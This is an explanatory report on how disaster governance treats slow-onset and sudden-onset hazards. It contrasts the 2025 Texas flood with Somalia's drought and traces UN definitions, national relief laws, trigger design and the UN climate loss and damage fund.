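# Slow-onset and sudden-onset hazards in disaster governance

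## Slow-onset and sudden-onset disasters, and how a trigger works

Governments, aid agencies and the United Nations classify disasters by how quickly they develop. Earthquakes and flash floods cause sudden-onset disasters, which strike within minutes or hours. Droughts and rising seas cause slow-onset disasters, which develop over months, years or decades. The distinction matters because much disaster relief starts when an official formally finds that a disaster exists, which opens a fund or grants a power. Many of the rules for that finding require something that happened on a particular date in a particular place, a requirement that floods meet easily but droughts often don't.

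### A flood and a drought

Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, in central Texas. The gauge at Hunt, about five miles downstream of a girls' summer camp, began rising around 3 a.m. and peaked at 37.52 feet at 5:10 a.m., according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). At least 135 people died, 117 of them in Kerr County, including 37 children.

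It is fairly clear when this disaster began, where it ended and which deaths it caused. It began at about three in the morning. The start could be dated to 3 July, when the local forecast office was already issuing flood alerts, but that moves it by a day at most. Most of the deaths happened in one county, along one river. Officials could count the dead person by person, and in September 2025 the only remaining doubt in Kerr County was about two people still missing.

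The same questions are harder to answer for the drought that struck Somalia in the early 2020s. The country has two rainy seasons a year, from April to June and from October to December. UNICEF's March 2023 press release, *New study finds that 43,000 “excess deaths” may have occurred in 2022*, gives five failed seasons in a row in its main text and six in its notes. Counting back from that March, five puts the first failure in late 2020 and six puts it in the spring of that year. Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024*, began their count of deaths in January 2022. None of these dates is a mistake, because the start of a drought depends on whether one measures rainfall, rivers or wells. The US Geological Survey explains in *When does a drought begin and end?* that weeks, months or even years can pass before people know that a drought is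 under way, and that the water level in a well may not reflect the missing rain for a year or more.

The end of Somalia's drought is no clearer than its start. Ouchtar and colleagues stopped their count in June 2024. Two years later, Naharnet's *Thousands flee yearslong drought in Somalia as hunger deepens and aid shrinks* (2026) reported that families were again leaving their homes, among them a mother who spent nearly two weeks on the road with five children before she reached the city of Baidoa. Floods then compounded the hunger and brought a new risk of famine, according to *SOMALIA*, an alert from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the system that governments, UN agencies and charities use to grade food crises. Whether 2026 belongs to the old drought or a new one depends on how droughts are counted. The disaster's location is also hard to define, because north-eastern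 Somalia was very short of food but had relatively few extra deaths, while most of the deaths were in the south and centre, including the region around the capital.

Somalia last held a census in 1975 and has no adequate register of deaths, so Ouchtar and colleagues had to estimate how many people died. They used 496 surveys, in which aid workers had asked households about recent deaths, to fit a statistical model that links death rates to a drought index, admissions for malnutrition, and suspected cases of measles and malaria. With this model they estimated a death rate for every district in every month. They multiplied these rates by population and got about 612,600 deaths from all causes between January 2022 and June 2024. They then subtracted the deaths that would have occurred at the rates of a calmer period to get excess mortality, the number of deaths above what one would expect.

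The estimated death toll depends on the calm period used for comparison. Compared with 2015–2016, the drought killed an estimated 71,100 people (95% interval 28,200 to 125,100). Compared with a period starting in 2020, the estimate is 104,700 (17,000 to 170,300). The share of deaths among young children is even less certain. UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related “excess” deaths may have occurred* (2025) gave the same total of 71,100 and put about 40% of the deaths among children under five, while the 2026 paper puts that share at 91%. The 2026 paper uses separate models for all ages and for young children, so its two results need not be consistent.

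Even the lowest of these bounds, 17,000 deaths, is more than a hundred times the toll of the Texas flood. Yet no one can say whether the drought caused a particular child's death from measles in Baidoa.

### How the UN defines the terms

The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) sets out the UN's current disaster vocabulary, which government-nominated experts drafted. The Assembly adopted the report in February 2017, replacing wording from 2009. Five of the report's terms are the most important.

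A *hazard* is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage, disruption or environmental degradation, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

The online glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines a *hazardous event* as the "manifestation of a hazard in a particular place during a particular period of time" (*Hazardous event*, 2017).

A *disaster* is a serious disruption of how a community or society functions, at any scale, that leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. It happens when hazardous events affect exposed and vulnerable people and property, and the means to cope are insufficient.

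A *slow-onset disaster* is one that "emerges gradually over time". The UN's examples are drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease.

A *sudden-onset disaster* is one set off by a hazardous event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly". Such events include earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, flash floods, chemical explosions, failures of critical infrastructure and transport accidents.

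The experts included a hazardous event in their definition of a sudden-onset disaster but not in their definition of a slow-onset one. The general definition of disaster, which covers both, does require hazardous events. Drought can count as one, since the UN sets no limit on the length of the "particular period" or the size of the place. Sea-level rise is harder to classify. The UN lists it as an example for slow-onset disasters, yet UNDRR's entry for *Hazard* places it among processes that may be drivers of hazard and risk, and so perhaps not hazards at all. The glossary therefore gives a government grounds both for and against treating the loss of a coastline as a disaster.

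In a briefing paper, the UN's office for coordinating humanitarian aid (OCHA, 2011) defined a slow-onset emergency as one that does not emerge from "a single, distinct event" but often from several events together.

### Four properties behind two labels

"Slow" and "sudden" describe speed, but people use them to convey four properties of a hazard, each of which can vary independently.

Whether a hazard's onset is slow or sudden depends partly on the system it hits. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), a review of terms that engineers use for critical infrastructure, proposes calling onset slow if the system changes faster than the hazard emerges. OCHA gives the example of river floods, which officials normally class as rapid although heavy rain upstream may take a month to reach the towns below. By the glossary's measure, such a flood is slow for a family that can pack in an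 afternoon but sudden for a ministry that needs three years to build a levee. A hazard that starts slowly can still cause sudden damage, because a system under gradual pressure can reach a tipping point and collapse.

How long a hazard lasts is separate from how quickly it begins. The UN classes both earthquakes and volcanic eruptions as sudden-onset, though an earthquake lasts seconds and a volcano may erupt for months. Engineers and ecologists call a very short disturbance, such as a chemical spill, a "pulse" and a sustained one a "press". The same solvent can cause a pulse if a factory spills it in an hour, or a press if it leaks into the groundwater for twenty years.

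The third property is how sharply the hazard is bounded in time and place, which determines whether an official can specify a start date, an end date and a list of affected counties. Drought's boundaries are hard to define because of its nature. *Drought Basics*, on the US government's drought website, describes drought as the absence of precipitation, in contrast with the presence of an event such as a hurricane or a fire.

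The last difference is attribution, meaning how easily anyone can trace a particular death or ruined field to the hazard. A drowning beside a flooded river is easy to attribute to the flood, but linking a pneumonia death in a hungry town to the hazard that caused the hunger requires a model.

The flash flood is fast, short, sharply bounded and easy to attribute, and the Somali drought is the reverse on all four counts. If every hazard resembled one of these two, a single pair of labels would do. Here are five hazards on all four properties:

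| Hazard | Speed of onset | Duration | Boundary in time and place | Tracing harm to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash flood | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Sharp | Easy for most deaths |
| Heatwave | Days | Days to weeks | Fairly sharp once someone sets a temperature threshold | Hard |
| Epidemic | Days to months | Months to years | Blurred | Often possible, by testing patients |
| Drought | Months to years | Months to years | Blurred | Hard |
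| Sea-level rise | Decades | No end in sight | Blurred | Hard for any single loss |

Heatwaves are the clearest mixed case. Like a storm, a heatwave has a first and last day and covers an area that a weather service can map. But its death toll, like a drought's, is hard to count directly. Heat kills largely by worsening heart and lung disease, so many victims' death certificates list another cause, and the toll appears only when statisticians compare that week's deaths with those of a normal week.

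An epidemic has roughly the opposite profile. Its first case usually goes unnoticed and deciding when it has ended takes judgement, but a laboratory test can often link an individual death to the pathogen. The two UN bodies that deal with epidemics classify them differently. UNDRR's glossary gives epidemic disease as an example of slow onset, while *Key Definitions*, from the World Health Organization's manual for its staff, states that public health emergencies can be of either kind.

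A relief rule that excludes slow-onset disasters will therefore shut out different people from one that excludes disasters without a date. Whether help arrives probably depends more on how clear a disaster's boundary is and how easily harm can be attributed to it than on how fast it develops, because officials have to document the boundary and the attribution.

### From hazard to help

There are usually four steps between a hazard and the release of money. Someone measures something, such as the height of a river, the number of wrecked houses or the share of children who are badly underweight. Someone entitled to ask for help then makes a request, often a local or national government asking the level above it. An authority makes a finding, which may be a disaster declaration, an official statement that a disaster exists. The finding releases money, staff or legal powers.

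The trigger is the condition that the finding has to meet. In general, a trigger is a condition set in advance that, once met, releases money, grants powers or creates a duty to report.

Flash flood alerts to phones in Texas follow a short version of this chain, with no request. Forecasters read radar and river gauges, decide whether to issue a flash flood warning, and tag it with the damage they expect. Warnings tagged "considerable" or "catastrophic" automatically set off alerts on mobile phones, while those at the lowest level do not. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the Austin/San Antonio office put one of the two higher tags on all its flash flood warnings so that every one would reach phones, because it considered its area very prone to flash floods. The people who make the finding can therefore adjust it to get the result they want, as this office did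 for a good reason.

Some triggers openly rely on judgement. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, through which UN agencies and other aid organisations coordinate, describes its criteria for an emergency scale-up of the whole aid system in general terms, without a number for each (IASC, 2024). It expects a scale-up to last up to six months, with one exceptional extension of three. The seven so far have averaged twelve months, and ending them remains a problem, as it is hard to judge when a crisis without a clear boundary has begun or ended.

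Written triggers come in two main forms. An *event-based trigger* requires a distinct occurrence with a date, a place and traceable harm. An *index trigger* fires when a measured quantity passes a set level, and the quantity often must stay past that level for a set time.

Suppose a farming district has a relief fund. Under an event-based rule, the governor may open it after a storm, flood or fire, on stated dates, that destroyed at least a fifth of the crop. Under an index rule, the fund opens when soil moisture has stayed in the driest tenth of readings on record for three months. If the rains fail and the crop is ruined, the governor can't give the dates the event-based rule requires, but the index rule opens the fund without anyone having to decide when the drought began. If twenty minutes of hail flatten the wheat, the governor can open the fund under the event-based rule, while the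 index rule pays nothing because the soil is wet.

That last failure is an example of basis risk, the chance that a trigger's measure doesn't match the actual harm. France has faced this problem with its clay soils, which shrink as they dry and swell when the rain returns, cracking the houses above them. *Predicting Drought and Subsidence Risks in France* (2021) describes the test the state has used since 2018 to decide whether a dry spell was abnormal. The state averages an index of soil wetness over three months (the July figure uses May, June and July) and compares the result with the same month in each of the previous 50 years. Averaging suits a slow hazard, but it also means that one extreme month counts for only a third of the figure. An earlier set of criteria had entirely missed the 2003 drought, which was extreme but confined to the summer.

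An index can also trigger action too late. The international test for famine includes a death rate above two people per 10,000 per day in an area, so the full test cannot be met until many people have died. In Somalia, the national death rate rose from 0.33 to 0.38 per 10,000 per day during 2022, according to an estimate UNICEF published in March 2023. National averages hide worse districts, but at rates like these, tens of thousands of extra deaths can accumulate among some 19 million people over thirty months without a declaration of famine. UNICEF described famine there as "narrowly averted".

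In 2011, OCHA staff gave only one practical reason for separating slow emergencies from fast ones, which was that slow ones leave time to act. They complained that agencies kept waiting for the acute phase and then used tools made for earthquakes. They wanted OCHA and its partners to agree on triggers beforehand, using data such as rainfall and food prices, partly because a trigger fixed in advance is harder to criticize as political. They also admitted that the belief that early response is cheaper still needed better evidence. Triggers have a drawback too, since someone has to choose the threshold and conditions that fall short of it don't prompt a response. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a guide on UNDRR's information site, notes that where response depends on fixed thresholds, early signals cannot lead to early action.

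Some harm never crosses any threshold that would trigger aid. In its paper, OCHA gave the example of acute malnutrition in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, which remained high even in years without a drought. It added that suffering, measured by malnutrition or excess deaths, is often greater in such places than where there is a clear trigger for aid. This kind of harm is continuous and widespread, with no distinct start or end and no single incident to isolate. An official filling in an event-based form has no date to enter. An index that compares this year with earlier years may show nothing unusual, because the earlier years were just as bad. What happens to such harm in law, relief budgets and records of loss?

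## How UN documents and national laws define a disaster

A government can pay relief for a slow disaster only if its rules count it as a disaster. These rules handle speed in three ways. Some don't mention it, including the UN's definition of a hazard and India's list of disasters that qualify for relief. Others, such as the UN's Sendai Framework and South Africa's disaster act, explicitly include slow disasters. The third approach is a special rule for dating slow disasters, which the European Union added when it revised its Solidarity Fund. The wording of these rules is limited evidence of what governments do, since a country can define disasters broadly and still send no help.

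### The UN definition of a hazard, 1992 to 2017

The UN's glossaries of 1992, 2004, 2009 and 2017 each define "hazard" differently. In 1992 its Department of Humanitarian Affairs called a hazard a "threatening event", or the probability that a damaging phenomenon would occur "within a given time period and area". This definition suits earthquakes, because it is useful to know the chance of a large one in the next fifty years, but it is much less suited to a coast that loses a metre every year, because the loss is already under way.

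In 2004 the UN's disaster reduction secretariat, now UNDRR, removed the time period and area from the definition of a hazard and added "human activity". Pollution now clearly qualified, as did human contributions to hazards that look natural. For example, levees can make a river flood deeper and faster, and filling a reservoir can set off earthquakes. But the secretariat kept the word "event" and added "physical" before it.

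The 2009 version defined a hazard as a dangerous phenomenon, substance, human activity or condition, without using the word "event". "Condition" was probably the most helpful word for slow harm in any of the four versions, because a condition doesn't have to happen at a particular moment. Contaminated ground, for example, is a condition for as long as it stays contaminated. The 2009 version also added lost livelihoods and services to the harms that count, which matters for drought because a drought can ruin a herding family without damaging any buildings.

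The current definition of a hazard, from 2017, covers a "process, phenomenon or human activity". "Process" includes gradual changes such as erosion and desertification. But the experts who drafted the definition also narrowed it in some respects by dropping "substance", "condition" and the mention of livelihoods. UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020) describes the 2017 wording as an expansion that added processes and activities, but activities had been included since 2004.

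The definition of "hazard" no longer includes a time and place, but the definition of "hazardous event" does, and every disaster must still involve a hazardous event. The distinction between the two terms doesn't translate well into every language. In Latin America, Spanish speakers use *amenaza* both for a threat that might cause damage and for an event that does.

Other entries in the same glossary fit sudden disasters best. According to the UN General Assembly report containing the glossary, disaster damage occurs "during and immediately after the disaster", and direct economic losses usually happen during the event or within the first few hours. This describes the Guadalupe flood well, but not a drought, in which a crop may take months to die. The experts did recognise that a disaster's effects can last a long time, and that the impact of frequent disasters can accumulate or "become chronic".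 This is about as close as the glossary comes to describing a standing condition, such as the Sahel's constant malnutrition.

### Paragraph 15 of the Sendai Framework

In March 2015, UN member states adopted the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, a voluntary plan that runs to 2030. Under paragraph 15, as reproduced in PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework at a Glance*, the framework applies to "sudden and slow-onset disasters", whether small or large, frequent or infrequent, and with natural or man-made causes. It also covers environmental, technological and biological hazards and risks.

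Paragraph 15 of the Sendai Framework covers slow-onset and sudden-onset disasters equally, so a government that plans only for storms and earthquakes is leaving out part of what it agreed to. States adopted the paragraph in 2015 without defining either term. Experts defined both a year later, in a note under "disaster" written to explain the paragraph. The paragraph does not create a fund or oblige anyone to declare a disaster.

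It was also unclear what the framework meant by "all hazards". The public health doctor Virginia Murray, who later led the work on a common list, recalled that in 2018 states were mostly reporting on natural hazards. States could also add their own entries to the UN's reporting system, and by October 2019 they had added about 1,200 separately named hazards in several languages, which UNDRR merged into 318.

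### The UN hazard list

UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC), an association of scientific academies and unions, set up a working group in May 2019 to settle what the term "hazard" covered. The group published a list of 302 hazards in 2020. The list has had 281 since a revision in 2025, according to PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025). Each hazard has a code and a short profile with a definition. Countries don't have to use the list.

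The list groups hazards by type, not by speed of onset. The eight types are meteorological and hydrological, extraterrestrial, geological, environmental, chemical, biological, technological, and societal. Both the types and the smaller clusters within them mix slow hazards with fast ones. Drought is in the precipitation-related cluster with hail and blizzards. Sea-level rise and wildfires are both environmental hazards, and coastal erosion is in the geological group with earthquakes.

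The working group considered other ways to sort hazards. UNDRR mentions grouping them by broad family, by cause, by the material or pathogen involved, and by scale, from local to global, but not by onset. That is odd, because the same review calls the rate of onset critical information for loss databases and contrasts drought, a "creeping phenomenon", with a flash flood. The group deliberately avoided a fixed hierarchy and recommended tags that would let users search the list in several ways, so a later version could include a tag for onset.

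Speed of onset did affect the classification of one mostly gradual hazard, soil erosion. UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) explains that the reviewers moved it from the environmental hazards to the geological ones because rapid-onset events, such as earthquakes and landslides, can trigger it.

For slow hazards, the criteria for inclusion in the list matter more than the way the list is sorted. In 2020 a hazard qualified only if it could affect a whole community, there were ways to prevent or respond to it, and it had "measurable spatial and temporal components". Speed was not a criterion. Measles was included because outbreaks are distinct in place and time. Electronic waste builds up over years and its effects can spread widely, but it was included because the waste itself collects at disposal sites. Thunderstorm asthma begins and ends with the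 weather that causes it, but it was excluded because it tends to affect individuals and the group knew of no specific measures to prevent it.

The group also left out whatever it considered an underlying driver of risk, giving climate change as its main example. Meteorologists usually define climate by averaging the weather over 30 years, a longer and broader measure than most hazard definitions use. But drivers are hard to separate from hazards. In 2016 the UN's experts named soil degradation, deforestation, loss of biodiversity, salinization and sea-level rise as possible drivers. All five are now on the list, salinization under the name "Salinity & Sodicity". An official can therefore enter a code for sea-level rise in a loss record, but there is no code for the climate change behind it.

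Drought meets the test of time and space when it is defined by a threshold. UNDRR and ISC's *Hazard Information Profiles* (2021) describes drought as a slow-onset phenomenon that "gradually intensifies", yet defines it as a shortage of rain below a certain threshold, over a large area, for longer than a month. One common measure, the Standardized Precipitation Index, works much like France's soil index but uses rain. A weather service compares total rainfall over one to 24 months with the same period in earlier years, ideally at least 30 of them. Zero means that the total is the median, and negative values mean that it is drier. At minus one, roughly one year in six would be drier still. Once an official has chosen a threshold, the index gives a start date, an end date and a map of the affected area.

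The dates depend on the period the index covers. After one wet season, a three-month index may show that the drought has ended while a 24-month index still shows a severe one. The dates also depend, as in Somalia, on whether the official looks at rainfall, rivers or wells. The profile adds two more options, what crops need and the supply of some economic good. A threshold lets officials treat drought as an event, and the argument shifts from when the drought began to which index to use.

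UNDRR suggests that officials could record gradual losses from coral bleaching, salinization, desertification and coastal erosion by year instead of by event. This would require extra categories of data, and the catalogues that give every event a unique number would need rethinking. Officials would also have to show that the environmental change caused the loss, the same difficulty that made the deaths in Somalia so hard to count.

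### Draft and binding law

International law has no general treaty on disasters yet. In 2016 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts treaties for the UN, finished a set of draft articles on protecting people in disasters. It defined a disaster as a calamitous "event or series of events" that causes great harm, such as widespread loss of life or mass displacement, and seriously disrupts society. The definition does not mention onset, but the commissioners wrote in their commentary that it covers slow-onset disasters, such as drought and sea-level rise. The phrase "series of events" fits a run of failed rainy seasons. Sea-level rise is harder to divide into events, so a state could cite the article's wording to exclude it or the commentary to include it. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided that states should conclude a binding treaty on protecting people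 in disasters by the end of 2027, which gives negotiators a chance to include slow-onset disasters explicitly.

South Africa's binding legal definition of a disaster covers slow-onset events. The *Disaster Management Act, 2002* defines a disaster as a "progressive or sudden, widespread or localised, natural or human-caused occurrence" that causes or threatens to cause death, injury, disease, damage or significant disruption of community life. The occurrence must also be too large for the people affected to cope with using only their own resources.

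Both conditions suit slow disasters quite well. Because a threat is enough, officials don't have to wait until people have died. Having to wait is the main weakness of the test for famine. The Act also measures a disaster against what people can cope with, so the third year of a drought can qualify even if the rains were no worse than in the first. By then, families may have sold their animals and used up their savings. Long-standing harm may not qualify, because a disaster still has to be an "occurrence", and chronic malnutrition that is as bad this year as it was last year may not be one. The wording also leaves open how quickly officials will act and how much they will spend.

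India's legal definition of a disaster is broader than the list it uses for relief money. The Disaster Management Act of 2005 defines a disaster as a catastrophe, mishap, calamity or grave occurrence beyond the affected community's capacity to cope. A heatwave that killed hundreds of people could meet that definition. But the national and state relief funds pay out according to a separate list of notified disasters. Under the funding rules that ran until March 2026, the list covered cyclones, droughts, earthquakes, fires, floods, tsunamis, hailstorms, landslides, avalanches, cloudbursts, pest attacks, and frost and cold waves, but not heatwaves.

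Heatwaves were missing from India's national list of disasters eligible for relief funding. Speed of onset cannot be the reason, because the list included drought, which develops more slowly than a heatwave, and cold waves, which develop at about the same speed. States could spend up to a tenth of their relief fund on local disasters that they notified themselves, and Kerala and Odisha were among the states that did so for heat. In these states, relief for a family that lost someone to heat depended on a decision by the state government and on how much of that tenth was left.

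The European Union set up its Solidarity Fund in 2002 to help countries pay for recovery from major disasters. A government has to apply within 12 weeks of the first damage, but during a drought the 12 weeks might run out before anyone has noticed the damage. Under a rule that EU lawmakers added in 2014, the 12 weeks for disasters that unfold progressively start on the day public authorities first take official action against the disaster's effects.

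The rule takes the start date from a recorded government action, so nobody has to decide when a drought began. It also gives the government some control over its deadline, because delaying the first restrictions on water use delays the start of the 12 weeks. Cyprus got about €7.6 million from the fund for a drought in 2008, six years before lawmakers added the rule, so the rule was not strictly necessary for a drought to receive money. To be paid, an applicant still has to show that the direct damage is above a threshold, and for a drought the damage is harder to establish than the date.

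## Slow-onset events in the UN climate negotiations

In 2010, governments in the UN climate negotiations agreed on their own list of slow-onset events, six years before UN experts finished the disaster vocabulary. The list omits drought, one of the disaster experts' main examples of slow-onset hazards. It came out of an argument over who should pay for *loss and damage*, which in the climate talks means harm from climate change through both extreme weather and slow-onset events. Small island states have been raising this question since 1991.

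### What the island states proposed

In 1991, while governments were still drafting the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), Vanuatu made the first proposal on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States. It called for an international insurance pool to compensate small islands and low-lying coastal developing countries for loss and damage from sea-level rise. Industrialised countries would fund the pool in proportion to their national income and carbon dioxide emissions. The islands would pay no premium, so this was insurance only in a loose sense. Other governments rejected the pool but kept the word "insurance" in Article 4.8 of the convention, among the kinds of action they promised to consider.

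In December 2008 the alliance made a new proposal with three parts. An insurance part would help vulnerable countries cope with the cost of more frequent and severe extreme weather. A rehabilitation or compensation part would pay for harm that builds up from gradual changes such as sea-level rise, warmer land and seas, and ocean acidification. A risk management part would supply both with assessments and advice. Developed countries would again pay, according to their emissions and wealth.

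Island states were the first to treat slow-onset harm as a separate category in the UN climate negotiations, because they wanted payment for losses that no insurer would cover.

### The Cancun list

At the Cancun climate conference in December 2010, governments started a work programme on loss and damage. Paragraph 25 of their decision, 1/CP.16, mentioned both extreme weather and slow-onset events, and a footnote listed eight slow-onset events: desertification, salinization, loss of biodiversity, degraded land and forests, retreating glaciers and their effects, more acidic oceans, higher temperatures, and sea-level rise. Governments also asked for views on an insurance facility for severe weather and, separately, on rehabilitation after slow-onset events. They thus kept both parts of the island states' design but left out the word "compensation".

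The list of slow-onset events used in the negotiations omits drought and heatwaves. *Slow onset events* (2012), a technical paper by the UNFCCC secretariat, classifies drought as an extreme weather event, though one closely linked to slow changes in the climate. It also classifies heatwaves as extremes, following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Under this classification, a rise in average temperature is a slow-onset event, but the heatwaves through which most people experience that rise are extreme weather.

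| Harm | UN disaster vocabulary | Climate talks |
|---|---|---|
| Desertification | Slow-onset | On the Cancun list |
| Sea-level rise | Slow-onset, though perhaps only a driver of risk | On the Cancun list |
| Drought | Slow-onset | Extreme weather |
| Epidemic disease | Slow-onset | Not on the Cancun list |
| Rising temperatures | Not among the examples of either kind | On the Cancun list |
| Heatwave | Not among the examples of either kind | Extreme weather |

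The secretariat defined slow-onset events as the result of small changes over many years or of "an increased frequency or intensity of recurring events", which makes it less clear how to classify drought. Under this definition, a single drought would be an extreme event, but a series of worsening droughts would be a slow-onset event. The same would apply to heatwaves.

Governments wrote that slow-onset events "include" the eight on their list, so they can treat drought as one without amending anything. In practice, though, officials copy the list. The secretariat did so in 2012 and 2013, and in 2025 the staff of the UN's loss and damage fund took the same eight from a UNFCCC guide to sea-level rise. Harms on the list already have a claim to attention from expert groups and funds, while someone has to argue the case for any other harm.

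The public record does not explain why drought was left out of the footnote, because delegates settle such wording in small drafting groups that publish no minutes. Only Bolivia objected when the conference adopted the Cancun package, saying that the promised emission cuts were too weak. Countries openly disagreed about what the category would entitle anyone to. Island states and the least developed countries wanted payment, while the United States and other developed countries resisted any wording that implied liability.

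### Gaps in institutions and money

The 2012 paper drew on four expert meetings, three regional and one for small island states. The UNFCCC secretariat concluded that slow-onset events were already harming developing countries, and that the losses would probably grow significantly even if countries cut emissions and adapted. It saw a need for financial instruments suited to gradual harm, including the "residual risk" that remains after those efforts.

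It also found that slow and sudden harm make each other worse. In one part of Florida, once the sea had reached a critical level, upland forest and freshwater wetland gave way to mangroves quite suddenly after a single storm surge. Someone recording that loss could reasonably classify it as either slow-onset or sudden-onset.

The second paper, UNFCCC's *Gaps in existing institutional arrangements within and outside of the Convention* (2013), surveys 265 arrangements, such as treaties, networks, research centres and funds, 120 of which were global. None covered every aspect of loss and damage. In most regions, more arrangements focused on extreme weather than on slow-onset events. The global arrangements for slow-onset risks were mostly regulatory frameworks under UN agencies or environmental treaties, which set rules but don't usually pay for losses. The core funding for work on loss and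 damage came from funds meant for adaptation.

The secretariat warned that the regional count was not a full measure of work on slow-onset events. The count drew on information from 40 organisations and the secretariat's own desk research, and it excluded national bodies such as coastal defence ministries. Because it counted institutions rather than money, a large fund for sea-level rise would have counted the same as a small network on storms.

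### Why insurers cover storms and not the rising sea

Insurance spreads a loss among many people who might suffer it. If an island has a harbour that would cost $10 million to replace, and a storm strong enough to destroy it comes on average once in 50 years, the expected loss is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000 a year. The insurer has to add something for its costs, its profit and the capital it holds against bad years. If it adds 50%, the island pays $300,000 a year, or $6 million over 20 years.

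The chance of at least one such storm in those 20 years is about one in three (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), so the island has about a two in three chance of getting nothing back. The policy can still be a sensible purchase, because an island that loses its harbour in the third year hasn't had time to save $10 million.

Now suppose the threat is the sea, which is certain to make the harbour useless after 20 years. The insurer knows it will pay $10 million, so it must collect $500,000 a year to break even. With the same half added, the island pays $750,000 a year, or $15 million in total for a payout of $10 million. A certain loss requires less capital in reserve, so the insurer might add only a tenth, but the island would still pay $11 million. It would do better to put $500,000 a year in the bank. Interest would lower all these figures without changing the comparison.

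Pooling risk across many islands doesn't help much either, because the sea rises for all of them. Pooling works for storms because a storm usually hits only one or two members in a given year, and the premiums of the others cover the damage.

Life insurers can cover death, although it is certain, because its date is uncertain. The date of a coastal loss is also uncertain. According to the UNFCCC secretariat, satellites measured a global sea level rise of about 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2009. At that rate a metre would take 300 years, but the secretariat also noted that faster loss of the polar ice sheets had made a metre or more possible by 2100. An insurer could in principle sell cover against the faster rise. However, life insurers rely on their customers dying in different years, and a faster rise would bring claims from every island at about the same time.

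If donors paid the premiums, the island would gain even from a bad insurance policy, but the donors could give it the same money directly and avoid paying the insurer's share. The 2008 design therefore had a compensation part as well as an insurance part.

Drought develops slowly, but insurers can price it because it comes at uncertain intervals and eventually ends. The same is true of heatwaves. The eight events on the Cancun list, by contrast, mostly keep building up. The list therefore separates insurable from uninsurable harm better than it separates fast events from slow ones, whether or not the drafters intended that.

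### The Warsaw Mechanism and the Paris Agreement

Governments met in Warsaw a week after the secretariat issued its 2013 survey. Developing countries' negotiators walked out of one late-night session on loss and damage. The final dispute was over the word "under", which would place the new body under the existing framework for adaptation. Developing countries argued that loss and damage begins where adaptation fails, and a coast that is being permanently submerged is the clearest example. The word stayed in, and governments agreed to review the arrangement in 2016.

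The Warsaw International Mechanism, which that conference created, is meant to improve knowledge, coordination and support, but it has no money of its own to pay for losses. An executive committee runs it, and one of the committee's permanent expert groups, which has its own work plan, works on slow-onset events. The committee also published the guide to sea-level rise from which the fund's staff copied the Cancun list.

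In Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments recognised the importance of dealing with loss and damage from both extreme weather and slow-onset events, and named eight areas in which they might cooperate. Three of these, early warning systems, emergency preparedness and risk insurance, work best against extremes. "Slow onset events" is also on the list, but the article names no tool for dealing with them. The United States had insisted on limiting the article, and governments agreed in the accompanying decision that it "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

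### The fund's rules

Governments agreed at the 2022 climate summit in Egypt to create a fund for loss and damage, and brought it into operation a year later. Its mandate covers economic and non-economic harm from climate change, "including extreme weather events and slow onset events", according to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. During the drafting in 2023, some negotiators from developed countries argued that the fund should concentrate on slow-onset harm because humanitarian agencies and insurers already dealt with sudden disasters. Developing countries refused because they wanted help with both.

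FRLD's *Proposal for the start-up phase of the Fund* (2025) gives the board options for how the fund might start work. In it, the fund's staff described support for slow-onset harm, especially non-economic harm, as a key gap in climate finance. But they proposed fast payments only for extreme weather, with money going straight to the country's finance ministry once a trigger agreed in advance was met. For slow-onset events, an earlier outline had offered only "preparing modalities", meaning working out how to pay.

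Countries facing slow harm would instead apply for long-term programmes divided into phases, and completing each phase would release the money for the next. This suits them in some ways, because the board would commit the money for the whole programme when it approved it, and a country could change its plans between phases as the coast or the soil changed. But the programmes would compete for money with advance agreements on extreme weather, because the fund would have to hold back the full sum for each agreement whether or not the disaster came.

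Drought fits neither of the FRLD's definitions well. The staff defined extreme weather events as "single and discrete occurrences" and gave hurricanes, floods, heatwaves and storm surges as examples. For slow-onset events, they used the eight listed in the Cancun Agreements. A government with five failed rainy seasons would have to present them as one discrete occurrence, or as land degradation or desertification. It might well succeed, since the fund lets countries decide what they need, but a government would not have to make this argument after a flood.

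The loss and damage fund's board met in Barbados in April 2025 and adopted a $250 million start-up phase, with grants of $5 million to $20 million. At least half of the money is for small island states and the least developed countries, according to *$250 Million Approved for Initial Phase of Loss and Damage Fund*, by CVF-V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries. This guarantee reserves money by type of country rather than type of harm, but it may still help with slow-onset harm indirectly because low-lying islands suffer so much of it. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, described the phase as open to needs arising from both extreme and slow-onset events. The fund used similar words when it invited requests at the November 2025 climate summit (EIN Presswire, 2025).

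### The first requests and the first money

By the end of June 2026 the fund had 176 requests in its formal pipeline, worth $2.8 billion. Staff had finished processing four, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, with a combined budget of $77.4 million. Hong (2026) reported in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* that the board did not consider any of the four at its July meeting in Manila. The board added $92 million to the start-up phase and postponed the first approvals until a meeting on 15–18 December.

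None of the four requests seems to be for slow-onset harm alone. The consultancy ECO Ltd Group describes them as recovery from Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica, a response to floods in Nigeria, and programmes covering several hazards in Côte d'Ivoire and Haiti. The two mixed programmes may include erosion or salinization. It is unclear how much of the full $2.8 billion is for slow-onset harm. The board asked its staff to break the requests down by categories including region, country group, theme and stage of review, but Hong does not list speed of onset among them.

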